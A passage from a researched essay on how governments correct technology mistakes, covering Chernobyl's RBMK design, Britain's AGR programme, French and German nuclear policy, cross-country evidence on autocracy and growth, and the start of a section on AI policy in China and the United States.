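On 30 November 1975 a fuel channel failed at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, and radioactivity escaped. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect. But the following May a commission of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design called for a faster emergency shutdown system and new calculations of what happened when water turned to steam. Shteynberg's commission inferred from this that the ministry's experts had understood that the design was at fault. Nobody told the people who ran the other RBMK stations, and the operators at Chernobyl never learned what had caused the accident.

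Late in 1983 engineers measured the control-rod effect while starting up a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania, and again at Chernobyl's fourth reactor, which later exploded. This time the chief designer informed every RBMK station and recommended that operators never fully raise more than 150 of the 211 rods. The limit was never added to the operating rules, and the promised changes to the rods did not happen. The IAEA's safety advisers concluded that many people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise.

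Autocrats often use secret services as a substitute for a free press, but the Soviet security police, the KGB, had only a partial picture of the dangers at Chernobyl. An accident there in September 1982 remained secret, according to a KGB document published by the Wilson Center (1982). Two years later a KGB colonel warned the agency's office in the town beside the plant that the RBMK's design flaws could cause serious accidents (Turko (1984), in *Report from Colonel M.A. Turko*). He listed missing emergency systems, weak pipe joints and the lack of a protective shell, but not the two most important flaws, the void coefficient and the control rods.

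Soviet physicists in the 1940s knew that a bomb test would expose any mistake at once. An unsafe reactor, however, can run for years without an accident, and each of those years makes it look safe. The Soviet regulator did not provide an independent check either, because until 1984 it was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design.

Much of the fix was simple and quick. Less than six weeks after the Chernobyl explosion, officials announced that they would put extra neutron absorbers in every RBMK, keep more control rods in the core and stop operators from raising the rods completely. They had waited more than ten years after the Leningrad accident to do this.

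### Blame shifts from the operators to the design

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986 during a test of whether a slowing turbine could keep the cooling pumps running. Operators planned to begin at 700 megawatts of heat, but the power fell almost to nothing, and they could raise it only to 200 even after pulling out nearly all the control rods. They started the test anyway, and the emergency shutdown that followed probably made the power surge worse. About thirty people died within months. A UN study in 2005 expected about 4,000 deaths in all among clean-up workers and evacuees, while Greenpeace put the toll at 200,000 by 2004.

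The leadership soon heard that the reactor was partly to blame. On 3 July Boris Shcherbina, who headed the government inquiry, told the Politburo that RBMK reactors were "potentially dangerous" and that work on new ones should stop, according to documents described in *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya 2020). In August, at an IAEA meeting in Vienna, Soviet experts attributed the accident mainly to an extremely unlikely series of violations by the operators. They admitted that the design had made the accident worse (Los Angeles Times, *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*) and described the void coefficient, but they did not mention the control-rod flaw.

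The IAEA's advisory group found the Soviet account plausible and based its first report on it. Western analysts had trouble reproducing the power surge from the void coefficient alone, and some proposed that the falling rods had added to it. Soviet experts confirmed in 1987 that the effect existed. Shteynberg's commission later showed that several of the supposed violations had broken no rule. For example, no rule forbade operators to run the reactor below 700 megawatts, although such a rule was needed. The operators had broken a rule about how many rods to keep in the core, but nobody had told them that it protected them from an explosion. The instrument that calculated the number stood 50 metres from the control desk and took at least ten minutes to produce a result.

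In its 1992 report, INSAG-7, the advisory group moved much of the blame to the reactor's design and to a regulatory system that could not resist pressure for production. It still faulted the operators, above all for changing the test as they went along. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who had supervised the test, disputed some of the group's physics in the industry magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

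The correction came in stages as Soviet politics opened up. The Politburo knew in 1986, but the public explanation changed substantially only after 1990, when a new regulator could appoint a commission to question the designers. The Communist Party was losing its monopoly on power at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the correction came from greater openness and how much from the change of regime.

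### Britain backs its own reactor

In May 1965 the British minister of power, Frederick Lee, announced that a new station at Dungeness, on the south coast of England, would use the advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR), designed by the Atomic Energy Authority, the state nuclear research body. The Central Electricity Generating Board, which owned the power stations, had said it would also consider American water-cooled designs (Hansard (1965), the record of parliamentary debates). The board published its economic comparison two months after Lee's announcement.

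The authority and the board had assessed the bids together. Kelsey's *When Missions Fail* (2023) uses government archives to show that many officials doubted the result. Alec Cairncross, who headed the government's economists, suspected that the assessment favoured the AGR. Treasury officials wondered how the reactor had become competitive so quickly, but felt they lacked the expertise to argue. Scientific advisers at the Ministry of Power could not form an independent view because the generating board refused to give them the information. Others in the ministry feared that the pressure vessel's design was unfinished and could become much more expensive.

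Labour ministers overrode the doubts because they wanted to export the AGR, and they could hardly sell it abroad while questioning it at home. In October 1966 James Callaghan, the chancellor, told his officials that it would be unwise to disrupt the programme and risk "damage to export prospects", but no foreign country ever bought an AGR.

The only AGR anyone had built was a 30-megawatt prototype, and Dungeness B was to have two reactors of 660 megawatts each. The contractor could not handle the increase in scale and collapsed in 1969, according to Nuclear Engineering International. By then work had begun on three more AGR stations, and work on a fourth began in 1970. Dungeness B should have opened in 1970 but first supplied electricity in 1983, after its cost had more than doubled in real terms. It shut down for repairs in 2018 and never restarted (World Nuclear News' *EDF Energy permanently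 closes UK's Dungeness B*, 2021).

### Henderson's two errors

David Henderson, an economist who had worked in the Treasury and the Ministry of Aviation, published *Two British Errors* in 1977. He estimated that the AGR and Concorde had together lost Britain £4.4 billion in 1975 prices, more than twelve times what all British universities spent on research and development. In a radio talk he ranked both among the three "worst civil investment decisions in the history of mankind"; the third was the Soviet supersonic airliner.

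Henderson's upper estimate of the loss from the AGR alone was £2.1 billion. That figure depends on what Britain would have built instead, and he assumed American reactors at American prices. Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme* points out that his figures imply a cost of about £800 million, in 1987 prices, for Sizewell B, the one American-type reactor Britain built. It cost about £2 billion. The comparison is unfair to Henderson, because Sizewell B had no later copies to spread the design costs and came after the Three Mile Island accident in the United States had led regulators to demand more. Still, the loss was probably smaller than he thought. Once running, the AGRs supplied about a fifth of Britain's electricity for decades.

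Henderson's explanation, that state engineers who favoured the projects had too much control over the advice ministers received, has lasted better than his figure. British administrative habits made this worse, because each department presented a single view to the Cabinet, officials did not interfere in other departments' business, and nobody put their name to a forecast. Critics outside government could not examine the figures because they never saw them. Looking back in a 2013 magazine article, *The UK*, Henderson emphasised over-centralisation and the way governments, opposition parties, the media and the public had all accepted official scientific advice without question. Both main parties supported the projects, so elections could not correct the error.

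Kelsey's archival evidence mostly supports him. The Treasury suspected a biased assessment and officials at the Ministry of Power worried about the pressure vessel, but neither knew enough of what the other knew. Kelsey thinks the Treasury would surely have objected more strongly if it had. Britain had several independent reporters, in the sense used in the first section, but no one combined their reports.

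Ministers can distort information too. In Kelsey's account of Concorde, if anyone deceived the Cabinet, it was ministers and not engineers. In 1970 officials at the Ministry of Technology told their new minister, Geoffrey Rippon, that Concorde was "not an economic project" and that cancelling it would save around £150 million. Rippon told the Cabinet that it was too early to judge. The officials responsible for the state airlines advised their minister to argue for cancellation, but he avoided the question.

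Kelsey disagrees with Henderson's view that Whitehall had learned nothing. In 1971 the prime minister, Edward Heath, set up a small unit to advise the Cabinet across departments, and in 1977 it recommended switching to American reactors. Tony Benn, Labour's energy secretary, fought the recommendation, and the government ordered two more AGRs. The next government chose an American design in 1980, eleven years after the first contractor had failed. Changes of government did not always help. Labour ministers had expected to cancel Concorde after the 1970 election, but Labour lost.

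### France copies an American design

France decided with even less public argument and got a much better result. In March 1974, a few months after the first oil crisis, the prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced that France would build reactors much faster to replace imported oil. A commission of officials, engineers and industrialists had prepared the plan, and parliament did not vote on it. Hundreds of scientists signed an appeal against it in 1975, and in 1977 police killed a demonstrator at the site of an experimental reactor, but France kept building reactors. Nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from less than a tenth in 1974 to about three-quarters by 1990, and air pollution from power stations fell sharply.

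France had made its most important choice earlier, when it gave up its own gas-cooled reactor. Like Britain's, the reactor was a domestic design. The French atomic energy commission had developed it and President de Gaulle favoured it, but Électricité de France (EDF), the state company that had to buy and run the reactors, argued that American ones would be cheaper. De Gaulle left office in 1969, and his successor, Georges Pompidou, dropped the French design within months. The dispute took place mostly inside the state, but it was a real one, and EDF had its own engineers and figures, whereas in Britain the customer had signed a joint assessment with the designer.

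France then built the same few models many times. The French state auditor calculated in 2012 that construction had cost about €1,070 per kilowatt at the first station of this type and €2,060 at one of the last, in 2010 prices. Arnulf Grubler (2010), using less complete accounts, had found that costs more than tripled, which he called "negative learning". Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque later used the auditor's figures to argue that costs stayed under control while EDF repeated a model and rose when it moved to bigger, newer ones. Their explanation seems right, and it also fits Flamanville 3, a new design. EDF began building it in 2007 and expected to finish in five years for about €3.3 billion, but it took seventeen years and cost roughly four times as much.

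The French bet had other drawbacks. Planners overestimated how fast demand would grow, so by the late 1980s EDF had more reactors than it needed and a large debt. Reactors built to a uniform design also share its faults. After inspectors found cracks in safety pipes at one station in late 2021, EDF had to check similar reactors elsewhere, and in the summer of 2022 more than half of the fleet was idle, some of it for routine maintenance. That year, during a European energy crisis, France imported more electricity than it exported for the first time in over forty years.

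### Germany closes its reactors

Germany's decision was the most open of the four. Protesters had opposed nuclear power since the 1970s, and in 2000 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the electricity companies to phase it out. A 2002 law banned new reactors and limited how much more electricity each existing one could generate, based on a total operating life of about 32 years. The last would have closed in the early 2020s.

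In the autumn of 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's reactors by twelve years on average. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami in Japan led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi station. Three days later Merkel suspended the extension. The government soon ordered the seven oldest reactors off the grid, and an eighth that was already idle stayed shut. On 27 March her party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg after 58 years in office, and the Greens took over the state government. By the end of June the Bundestag had voted, by 513 to 79, to keep the eight reactors closed and shut the other nine by the end of 2022. After Russia cut gas supplies, the government let the last three run until 15 April 2023.

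Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated that the closures cost society €3–8 billion a year, mostly through deaths from air pollution. They used hourly data on power stations and a machine-learning model to work out which stations would have run if the reactors had stayed open, and found that coal stations and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity. An earlier version (Jarvis and colleagues, 2019) put the cost at $12 billion a year, with about 1,100 extra deaths a year according to the summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020). At that rate, four years of the phase-out would have killed more people than the UN study's estimate for Chernobyl. The death figure may be too high, since the published version's cost estimate is much lower. Even so, Jarvis and colleagues conclude that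 policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger of an accident to find the closures worthwhile.

These estimates compare the closures with keeping the reactors open. Several of the eight had nearly used up their allowances under the 2002 law, so Merkel's reversal shortened their lives much less relative to that law than to her own extension. On this view the extension was the hasty decision, since it lasted less than five months and overturned a compromise that had taken decades to reach. But the closures were based on little new evidence about German reactors. The government's reactor safety commission reported in May 2011 that the reactors were better protected than Fukushima against floods and loss of power.

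Democracies can reverse decisions too readily, particularly when the danger they avoid is dramatic and the harm they cause is spread thinly. Nobody can identify which Germans died from the extra coal smoke, just as few Indian newspapers reported the steady undernourishment that killed more people than a famine. Austria went further in 1978, when 50.5 per cent of voters rejected a completed reactor, which never started.

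Germany's 2011 suspension was sensible because waiting gave the government time to learn more, at the loss of only three months' output. But it was a mistake to make the closures permanent so soon. Japan also shut all its reactors, but it kept many in working order and has since restarted more than a dozen. China stopped approving new reactors within a week of the Fukushima accident, inspected its existing ones and resumed approvals in October 2012 under stricter rules. It now builds more reactors than any other country. China's leaders faced no election and little organised opposition, so they could pause without having to promise to end nuclear power. But French voters and politicians also changed their minds more slowly than Germany's. Parliament decided in 2015 to cut nuclear power to half of France's electricity, postponed the deadline and abandoned the target in 2023, after only one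 station had closed. German companies, by contrast, began dismantling their reactors, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them €2.4 billion in compensation.

### Technologies that are hard to correct

David Collingridge, who taught technology policy at Aston University, argued that some technologies are hard to correct whoever governs. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he wrote that a society can easily change a technology early on but doesn't yet know what harm it will do, and by the time it knows, change is slow and expensive. His later work, including *The Management of Scale* (1992), identified four features that make this dilemma worse, and nuclear power has all of them.

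When units are large, each mistake is big and a country builds too few to learn much from any one. Long lead times delay the evidence. If a government orders one station a year and each takes eight years to build, it will have ordered eight before the first produces electricity, compared with two if each takes two years. Britain started four more AGR stations long before Dungeness B worked, and France had begun more than thirty reactors by the time the first of Messmer's were running. Because stations need so much capital, most of the money is spent before they open, so even a bad one may be worth running. Kay (2002), in *Britain counts the cost of wasted energy*, argued that Britain should have abandoned its programme at any time in the 25 years after Lee's announcement, but that by 2002 closing the reactors would have cost more than keeping them. Special infrastructure, such as fuel factories,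 reprocessing plants and waste stores, is useless for anything else and gives its owners a reason to defend the programme.

Collingridge's argument explains why Britain corrected its programme so slowly despite having elections and a free press. It also suggests preferring technologies that come in small, quick, cheap units, as Taiwan did when it divided its chip programme into stages. But the Soviet Union was able to fix the RBMK even though the technology was inflexible. Engineers knew what to change and began within weeks of the 1986 Chernobyl accident. They had not done so earlier because no official was willing to admit that the design was dangerous. The German case also shows that an inflexible technology can be easy to stop and hard only to restart.

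### Openness or regime type?

Britain took about eleven years after the contractor's collapse to correct its error, and the Soviet Union took a little over ten after the Leningrad accident. If regime type had decided these cases, Britain should have been much faster. Although the Soviet error killed people and the British one cost money, both corrections were delayed for a similar reason. In each country, a small group that had designed the reactor also controlled the information about it.

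The case of Japan supports this reading, because Japan is a democracy whose nuclear experts were nearly as closed. In 2008 engineers at the company that owned Fukushima Daiichi calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could hit the station, several times the height its defences allowed for. The company asked for more studies and reported the estimate to the regulator only four days before the disaster. A parliamentary commission blamed collusion between the company, the regulators and the government, and called the accident "man-made".

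France is the main evidence against explaining these outcomes by openness alone. Its closed decision succeeded, partly because the American design was already proven and partly because a well-informed customer had been free to contradict the designers. This suggests that public participation matters less in choosing a technology than whether someone with different interests has the same data. Openness was also not enough in Germany, which decided very publicly but ignored the least vivid advice.

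Regime type still matters, because it affects how long a small group of experts can avoid outside scrutiny. British governments kept secrets too. In 1957 the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suppressed the full report on a reactor fire at Windscale, in north-west England, and it stayed secret for thirty years. But Henderson could attack the AGR in a lecture, a journal and a radio talk without risking arrest, and Japan's parliament published its findings sixteen months after the Fukushima accident. The Soviet account of Chernobyl took about five years to change, and it changed because the Communist Party was losing control of what people could say. Five countries cannot prove a general rule, but on this evidence secrecy among experts does more than the lack of elections to explain why errors begin. The lack of elections does more to explain why outsiders cannot stop them.

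## What statistics across many countries show

Famous cases like the Great Leap Forward and South Korea's steel mills may not be typical, so economists and political scientists have compared economic growth in well over a hundred countries. Growth is only a rough measure of how good a government's technology bets are, but it can show whether autocracies do worse on average and whether their results vary more.

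### The personalist penalty

Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, compared growth in 176 countries from 1961 to 2010. Growth averaged 2.4 per cent a year in democracies, 2.31 per cent in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37 per cent in personalist ones. At those rates, over fifty years, a country's income would roughly triple in the first two groups and roughly double in the third.

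These averages do not prove that personalist rule slows growth, because personalist rulers may take over countries that were already doing badly. The researchers therefore also look at how growth changes when a country's regime changes. They remove the effects of worldwide booms and slumps, and they control for income in the previous four years, since governments often fall during recessions.

The estimated effect of autocracy on income depends on how regimes are classified. Researchers tried eight published classifications. With five of them, income is 0.5 to 0.8 per cent lower in the first year after a country becomes an autocracy. With the other three, there is no clear difference. Gaps in the data explain part of the disagreement. For example, one of those three, Polity, has no scores for Congo during its wars and state collapse in the 1990s, and leaving out failing autocracies makes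 the rest look better. When the researchers filled the gaps in two of the smaller datasets, the estimates again showed lower income under autocracy, though the difference was still not statistically significant.

They then divided autocracies into personalist and institutionalised ones, using six measures of how concentrated power was. An autocratic penalty appeared with only two of the measures, and in both cases it fell on the personalist regimes, whose income was about 1 per cent lower than that of institutionalised autocracies in the first year. One of these two measures records such things as how many offices the ruler holds and whether a party or army constrains him, and the other counts the branches of government that can veto a policy.

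The six measures agree only weakly, with correlations from 0.12 to 0.46 (1 would mean perfect agreement), and they classify Mao's rule inconsistently. The finding that institutionalised autocracies match democracies is also uncertain. In one of the main comparisons, the autocracies' income is 0.03 per cent higher, with a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points either way. That range is wide enough to include a penalty as large as the one the same classification gives for autocracies as a whole.

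Personalist regimes had more unrest or civil war and either less private investment or worse schooling and child health, depending on the measure. Their public investment was not lower. Blattman and colleagues suggest that personalist rulers make worse decisions because subordinates hide bad news, but they do not test this. Their results fit the theory that isolated rulers make bad bets, but riots and cautious investors would also explain them.

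*Revisiting the Personalism and Economic Performance Debate* (Timoneda 2024) treats personalism as a matter of degree that can change over a regime's life. It finds that many regimes with high personalism scores perform quite well, and only those at the very top do significantly worse. This is compatible with the results above, because dividing regimes into personalist and non-personalist would average a few terrible regimes with many ordinary ones. It also fits the case of Park Chung-hee, who faced few constraints after 1972 but still allowed his economists to argue with him.

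Hybrid regimes, which mix elections with autocratic control, may also account for some of the penalty. *The Political U* (Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio, 2026), which covers about 170 countries from 1960 to 2024, finds that hybrid regimes have about 20 per cent lower GDP per capita. Blattman and colleagues find that the autocratic penalty shrinks and loses statistical significance when they exclude hybrids, but they conclude that the concentration of power matters rather than whether a regime is hybrid. Either way, established one-party states do not seem to be the main source of the penalty.

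### A wider spread of results

Autocracies differ from democracies more reliably in how much their results vary. *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* (Knutsen, 2018) calculates average growth in each decade since 1790, using data on 184 countries. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* (Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, 2025) does the same for 1960 to 2019, counting only countries that kept one type of regime for the whole decade. The table gives annual growth in per cent. The standard deviation measures how far results typically lie from the average.

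| | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Average, since 1790 (Knutsen) | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Standard deviation, since 1790 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Growth that 90 per cent of decades exceeded | 0.1 | −1.6 |
| Growth that 95 per cent of decades exceeded | −0.5 | −2.7 |
| Average, 1960–2019 (Millemaci and colleagues) | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Standard deviation, 1960–2019 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

In one autocratic decade in twenty, the economy shrank by at least 2.7 per cent a year, enough to lose about a quarter of its income over the decade. Knutsen's averages are harder to interpret, because most countries were autocracies in the nineteenth century, when growth was slow almost everywhere.

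People remember the cases at the ends of this range. Between 1950 and 2000, annual growth in income per person in the more autocratic countries ranged from about −2 per cent in Congo to nearly 6 per cent in Taiwan. In the more democratic countries it ranged from about 0.5 per cent in Venezuela to 5 per cent in Botswana.

Poverty does not seem to explain the difference. When Millemaci and colleagues leave out high-income countries, the standard deviation is still 3.4 for autocracies and 2.1 for democracies. Bad statistics may explain some of it, since errors in the figures look the same as real swings in growth.

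Part of the spread reflects lasting differences between countries. When Knutsen compares each country only with itself, the link between autocracy and unstable growth weakens, and it is no longer statistically significant when he simply divides countries into democracies and autocracies. His results for recessions hold up better. In the same kind of comparison, autocracy adds about 5 percentage points to the 34 per cent baseline chance that the economy will be shrinking five years later. Monteforte and Temple, in a separate study with Millemaci, find that democracy has made output less volatile since 1960.

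Among growth figures, the length of a slump is probably the closest measure of how quickly a government corrects its mistakes. Millemaci and colleagues cite research which found that autocracies are more likely to suffer severe and long collapses in output, and that crises last longer where political institutions are weak. This supports the idea that autocracies are slow to reverse their mistakes. But a slump can also last because the price of a country's main export stays low, which no government can correct.

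Knutsen also found that single-party regimes grew about 1 percentage point a year faster than personalist ones, and that autocracies with well-organised parties grew faster. But autocracies whose legislatures could question and investigate the executive grew slightly more slowly, if anything. So if institutions help an autocracy grow, an organised party seems to matter more than a parliament.

### Spread and permanent losses

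A wide spread of outcomes can be an advantage when a government can abandon a failing programme. The programme from the first section is equally likely to gain 100 or lose 80, and a bolder one might be equally likely to gain 200 or lose 180. Both are worth 10 on average. If the government can abandon either programme at a loss of 20 once it sees the result, the first is worth 40 and the second 90. The bolder programme is then better because its possible gain is larger and the loss is limited to 20 in both cases.

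If neither programme can be abandoned, both are still worth 10, but the bolder one can lose more than twice as much, so its wider spread of outcomes brings no benefit. A country that takes many risks therefore needs to be good at stopping failing programmes. Autocracies have more varied results, and judging by the evidence about slumps, they are probably worse at stopping the bad ones.

Losses also compound. Suppose an economy is equally likely to grow by 60 per cent or shrink by 40 per cent in a decade. It grows by 10 per cent on average, but after one good decade and one bad one its income is 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 times its original level. With steady growth of 5 per cent a decade, it would be 1.10 times that level. Averages across countries hide this because they offset one country's boom against another's collapse, even though the boom does not compensate the people who lived through the collapse.

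Growth figures understate this problem when the loss is human lives. China's output slumped deeply, then grew quickly again in the mid-1960s, but output figures don't count the tens of millions who died in the famine as a continuing loss. GDP per person can even rise when there are fewer people to share it.

### Good dictators or good luck?

In 2005 the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested whether leaders affect economic growth by studying those who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. The timing of such deaths is unrelated to the economy, so a consistent change in growth afterwards suggests that the leader had been affecting it. Growth changed after the deaths of autocrats, especially those who faced few constraints, but not after the deaths of democratic leaders.

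Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?* gives the example of Mozambique, whose president, Samora Machel, died in a plane crash in 1986. He had nationalised all private land, and the economy shrank by an average of 7.7 per cent a year under him. Under his successor, Joaquim Chissano, it grew by 2.4 per cent a year. But Mozambique's civil war also ended in 1992, so the change was not all due to Chissano. The method averages over many leaders' deaths and cannot measure the effect of one leader.

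Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to measure how much individual leaders contribute to economic growth, with a technique that researchers use to judge teachers by their pupils' test scores. Growth under a leader also depends on luck and on conditions that would make the country grow fast or slowly under any leader. The technique estimates how much of a leader's record is likely to be noise and shrinks the record's distance from the average to correct for it, in this case by a factor of about six.

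Of the 650 leaders studied, only about 45 had a detectable effect on growth, good or bad, and autocrats were no more likely than democratic leaders to be among them. Autocrats seem to vary more in quality, but growth in autocracies is also noisier, which makes their effects harder to detect. The leader with the largest measurable positive effect was Seretse Khama, who led Botswana after independence and won its elections. Most people judge leaders by average growth during their time in office, but this was a less accurate estimate of a leader's effect than assuming that no leader had any. This is partly because a country's growth in one decade is only weakly correlated with its growth in the next, at 0.3 on average, according to *National Leadership and Economic Growth*.

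Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, studied 133 countries between 1858 and 2010 and counted autocrats under whom growth was significantly above or below the average. If autocrats had no effect, about 2.5 per cent should fall into each group by chance. Of 661 autocrats, about 22 (3.3 per cent) were significantly good, which is not clearly different from chance, and about 45 (6.8 per cent) were significantly bad. Growth fell when the bad ones took power but did not speed up when the good ones did, so the good ones seem to have inherited their high growth.

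The count exaggerates the imbalance. Rizio and Skali's main comparison sets each autocrat against average growth in all countries, so an ordinary ruler of a country that always grows slowly can look like a bad one. It also uses average growth in office, which Easterly and Pennings found very unreliable. Comparing growth before and after each ruler took power gives better evidence, because a slump he inherited does not count against him, though bad rulers may come to power just as the economy is about to get worse.

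Both studies make it hard to defend autocracy by pointing to its best rulers. Some of those rulers probably did raise growth, but if economists cannot identify which ones from fifty years of data, their subjects and foreign backers are unlikely to recognise them when they take power.

### Reported growth and night lights

All these comparisons use growth figures reported by governments. To check such figures, the economist Luis Martinez compared reported GDP with each country's brightness at night, which satellites record and governments cannot easily fake. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* summarises the study, which covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. The same increase in light went with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate annual growth by about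 35 per cent, so true growth of 2 per cent would be reported as 2.7 per cent. At those rates, reported GDP would be about 15 per cent too high after twenty years.

An economy of office workers uses a different amount of light from one of steelworks, but the result holds when Martinez allows for many such differences. Martinez (2022) also finds that the exaggeration is greater when governments have more reason to exaggerate and fewer constraints on doing so, which is hard to explain by lighting alone. In the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, he explains that autocracies report trade honestly, because their trading partners keep records too, but inflate public investment and government consumption, which nobody outside can check. Large technology programmes fall under those headings, so their failures are among the easiest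 to hide.

If Martinez is right, institutionalised autocracies may not have grown as fast as democracies after all. Correcting their reported growth of 2.31 per cent for the average exaggeration he estimates gives about 1.7 per cent, well below the 2.4 per cent of democracies. The same correction lowers personalist growth to about 1 per cent. This calculation is rough because it applies an estimate for 1992 to 2013 to a period that began in 1961 and assumes that both kinds of autocracy exaggerate equally. Blattman and colleagues checked whether misreporting could explain the growth gap between the two kinds and found no consistent sign of it, but their check does not show that either kind reports honestly.

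Democratic governments also manipulate figures. Ho Fai Chan and colleagues used night lights to study democracies and found that overstating growth by 1 per cent was followed by a rise of about 0.5 per cent in support for the governing party.

Night-light data can help detect false official figures, but they don't measure what the ruler knows. Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier, told the American ambassador in 2007 that his province's GDP figures were "man-made" and that he preferred to look at electricity use, rail freight and bank lending. An autocrat with private indicators like these can publish false numbers and still make informed decisions, but Mao had no reliable ones in 1959.

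### Sudden changes of policy

Some political scientists study how smoothly governments adjust by collecting the yearly percentage change in spending on each budget item, such as health or roads. Budgets contain many tiny changes and a few enormous ones, because officials ignore a problem until they can no longer avoid it. If governments responded to problems as they arose, most changes would be moderate. The enormous changes, called policy punctuations, occur in every country studied, including democracies.

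Abrupt budget changes seem to be more pronounced under autocracy. Kwan Nok Chan and Shuang Zhao (2016), in *Punctuated Equilibrium and the Information Disadvantage of Authoritarianism*, found that Chinese budgets changed more abruptly than those of democracies. The pattern was weaker in regions with more labour disputes, presumably because officials learned from strikes about problems that nobody would otherwise have reported. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues (2017), in *Budgetary Change in Authoritarian and Democratic Regimes*, compared periods of autocracy and democracy in Brazil, Turkey, Malta and Russia, and also connected abrupt change with autocrats' poorer information.

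This is some of the most relevant evidence on delay before reversal because it concerns policy rather than growth. China showed the same pattern in a single policy when it ended zero-COVID after months of insisting that nothing would change. But whether a budget changes suddenly or smoothly doesn't show whether it is moving in the right direction. The studies also cover only a few autocracies.

### Innovation and long horizons

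The philosopher Karl Popper argued that open criticism helps societies find new ideas, so democracies ought to innovate more. *Does Democracy Cause Innovation?* (Gao, Zang and colleagues, 2017) tested this with data from 156 countries between 1964 and 2010. It compared countries that became democratic with others over the same years and found that democracy had no direct effect on the number of patents, how often later patents cited them or how original they were. Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation because many inventions are never patented and governments can pay companies to file more.

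Total factor productivity reflects the use of technology as well as its invention. In one of their comparisons, Blattman and colleagues find that productivity was about 1 per cent higher in institutionalised autocracies than in democracies, but no higher in personalist regimes. Of the results in the cross-country studies, this is the most favourable to autocracy. It fits Taiwan's experience of catching up, but may not hold at the technological frontier.

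Millemaci and colleagues test the claim that autocrats plan further ahead. They built an index of "long-term benevolence" from six scores that country experts gave each government. Three measure whether leaders give public reasons for changing policy, appeal to the common good and respect counterarguments. The other three measure how much spending goes to public goods rather than favoured groups, and how equal access to schooling and health care is.

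Democracies scored higher on the index in every decade from the 1960s to the 2010s, by at least 0.85 of a standard deviation after the researchers controlled for other differences between countries. Whatever the cutoff, a larger share of democracies than of autocracies scored above it. Singapore was the only autocracy among the twenty highest-scoring countries in the 2010s. Some autocracies grow very fast, but hardly any score near the top of the index. The researchers conclude that fast-growing autocracies probably grew because their rulers found growth useful for staying in power, not because those rulers were unusually far-sighted.

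Three of the six scores depend on something close to democratic debate, which biases the index against autocracies. A dictator who built reactors for the next generation without explaining himself would score badly on those three. The index does measure something real, since most of the results hold with fewer scores and the index tends to rise before public investment does. But a government can score well on schools and hospitals and still choose the wrong reactor.

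### From growth rates to technology bets

The cross-country studies are limited because countries don't change regime at random. South Korea and Taiwan became democracies after their fastest catching up, so a simple before-and-after comparison makes autocracy look better for growth, even though growth would have slowed anyway. The countries of the former Soviet Union held their first competitive elections as their economies collapsed, which makes democracy look bad. Controlling for earlier income reduces this problem but cannot remove it, because researchers cannot observe everything that leads to a change of regime.

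Most of the data also miss the cases most relevant to this question. Series that begin in 1960 leave out Lysenko's victory and most of the Great Leap Forward, and those that end in 2010 leave out China under Xi.

A bigger problem is that most technology bets are too small to affect national growth. David Henderson's highest estimate of Britain's loss on the advanced gas-cooled reactor equals about 2 per cent of the country's 1975 GDP. That was a serious waste of money, but it was spread over many years and would be almost invisible among the economy's ordinary ups and downs. A country with a strong enough private economy can also grow fast while its government makes one bad bet after another.

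None of these studies measures technology decisions directly. Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2016) came closer in *Does Infrastructure Investment Lead to Economic Growth or Economic Fragility?*, which compared 95 large Chinese road and rail projects with 806 transport projects in rich democracies. They concluded that China was no better at delivering such projects. However, roads and railways are familiar technologies, and China is only one autocracy.

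A direct test would need a list of large programmes in democracies and autocracies, with the dates when clear evidence of failure first appeared and when the government changed course. Researchers would have to choose the programmes by the size of the commitment, not by the outcome. Otherwise the list would be dominated by famous failures such as Concorde and the Great Leap Forward, and would miss programmes that worked or wasted money without attracting much attention.

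## State decisions about AI in China and the United States

The Great Leap Forward and Concorde became famous examples because of how they ended. AI allows a fairer test of the theories about regimes, since China and the United States are making very large commitments to it now and anyone can write down what each theory predicts before the results are known.

### Decisions that are hard to take back

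A government can change much of its AI policy with little loss, for example by rewriting a guideline or cancelling a software contract. Changing course is harder once it has concentrated investment in AI, let companies publish their models, moved public services onto AI systems or allowed the technology to advance very fast.

Investment is the most familiar irreversible bet. A data centre's building and power connection last for decades, but its thousands of chips lose most of their value within a few years. A government that builds too early therefore loses most of the chips' value even if customers eventually arrive, and it must still repay any money it borrowed.

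Publishing a model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, is hard to reverse. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, and no government can collect the copies. Chinese companies have published the weights of some of their best models, including GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, and the Chinese and US governments have so far let companies decide whether to publish. Any commercial loss from publishing fades as better models appear, but a dangerous ability lasts longer, because a model that can break into a hospital's computers remains useful to attackers until the hospital fixes the flaws.

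Public services come to depend on AI slowly. If an office hands its benefit claims to an AI system, it can go back to human caseworkers in the first month because they still work there. Suppose it had 100 caseworkers, loses 15 per cent of them each year and hires no replacements. After five years 44 are left, and they are out of practice.

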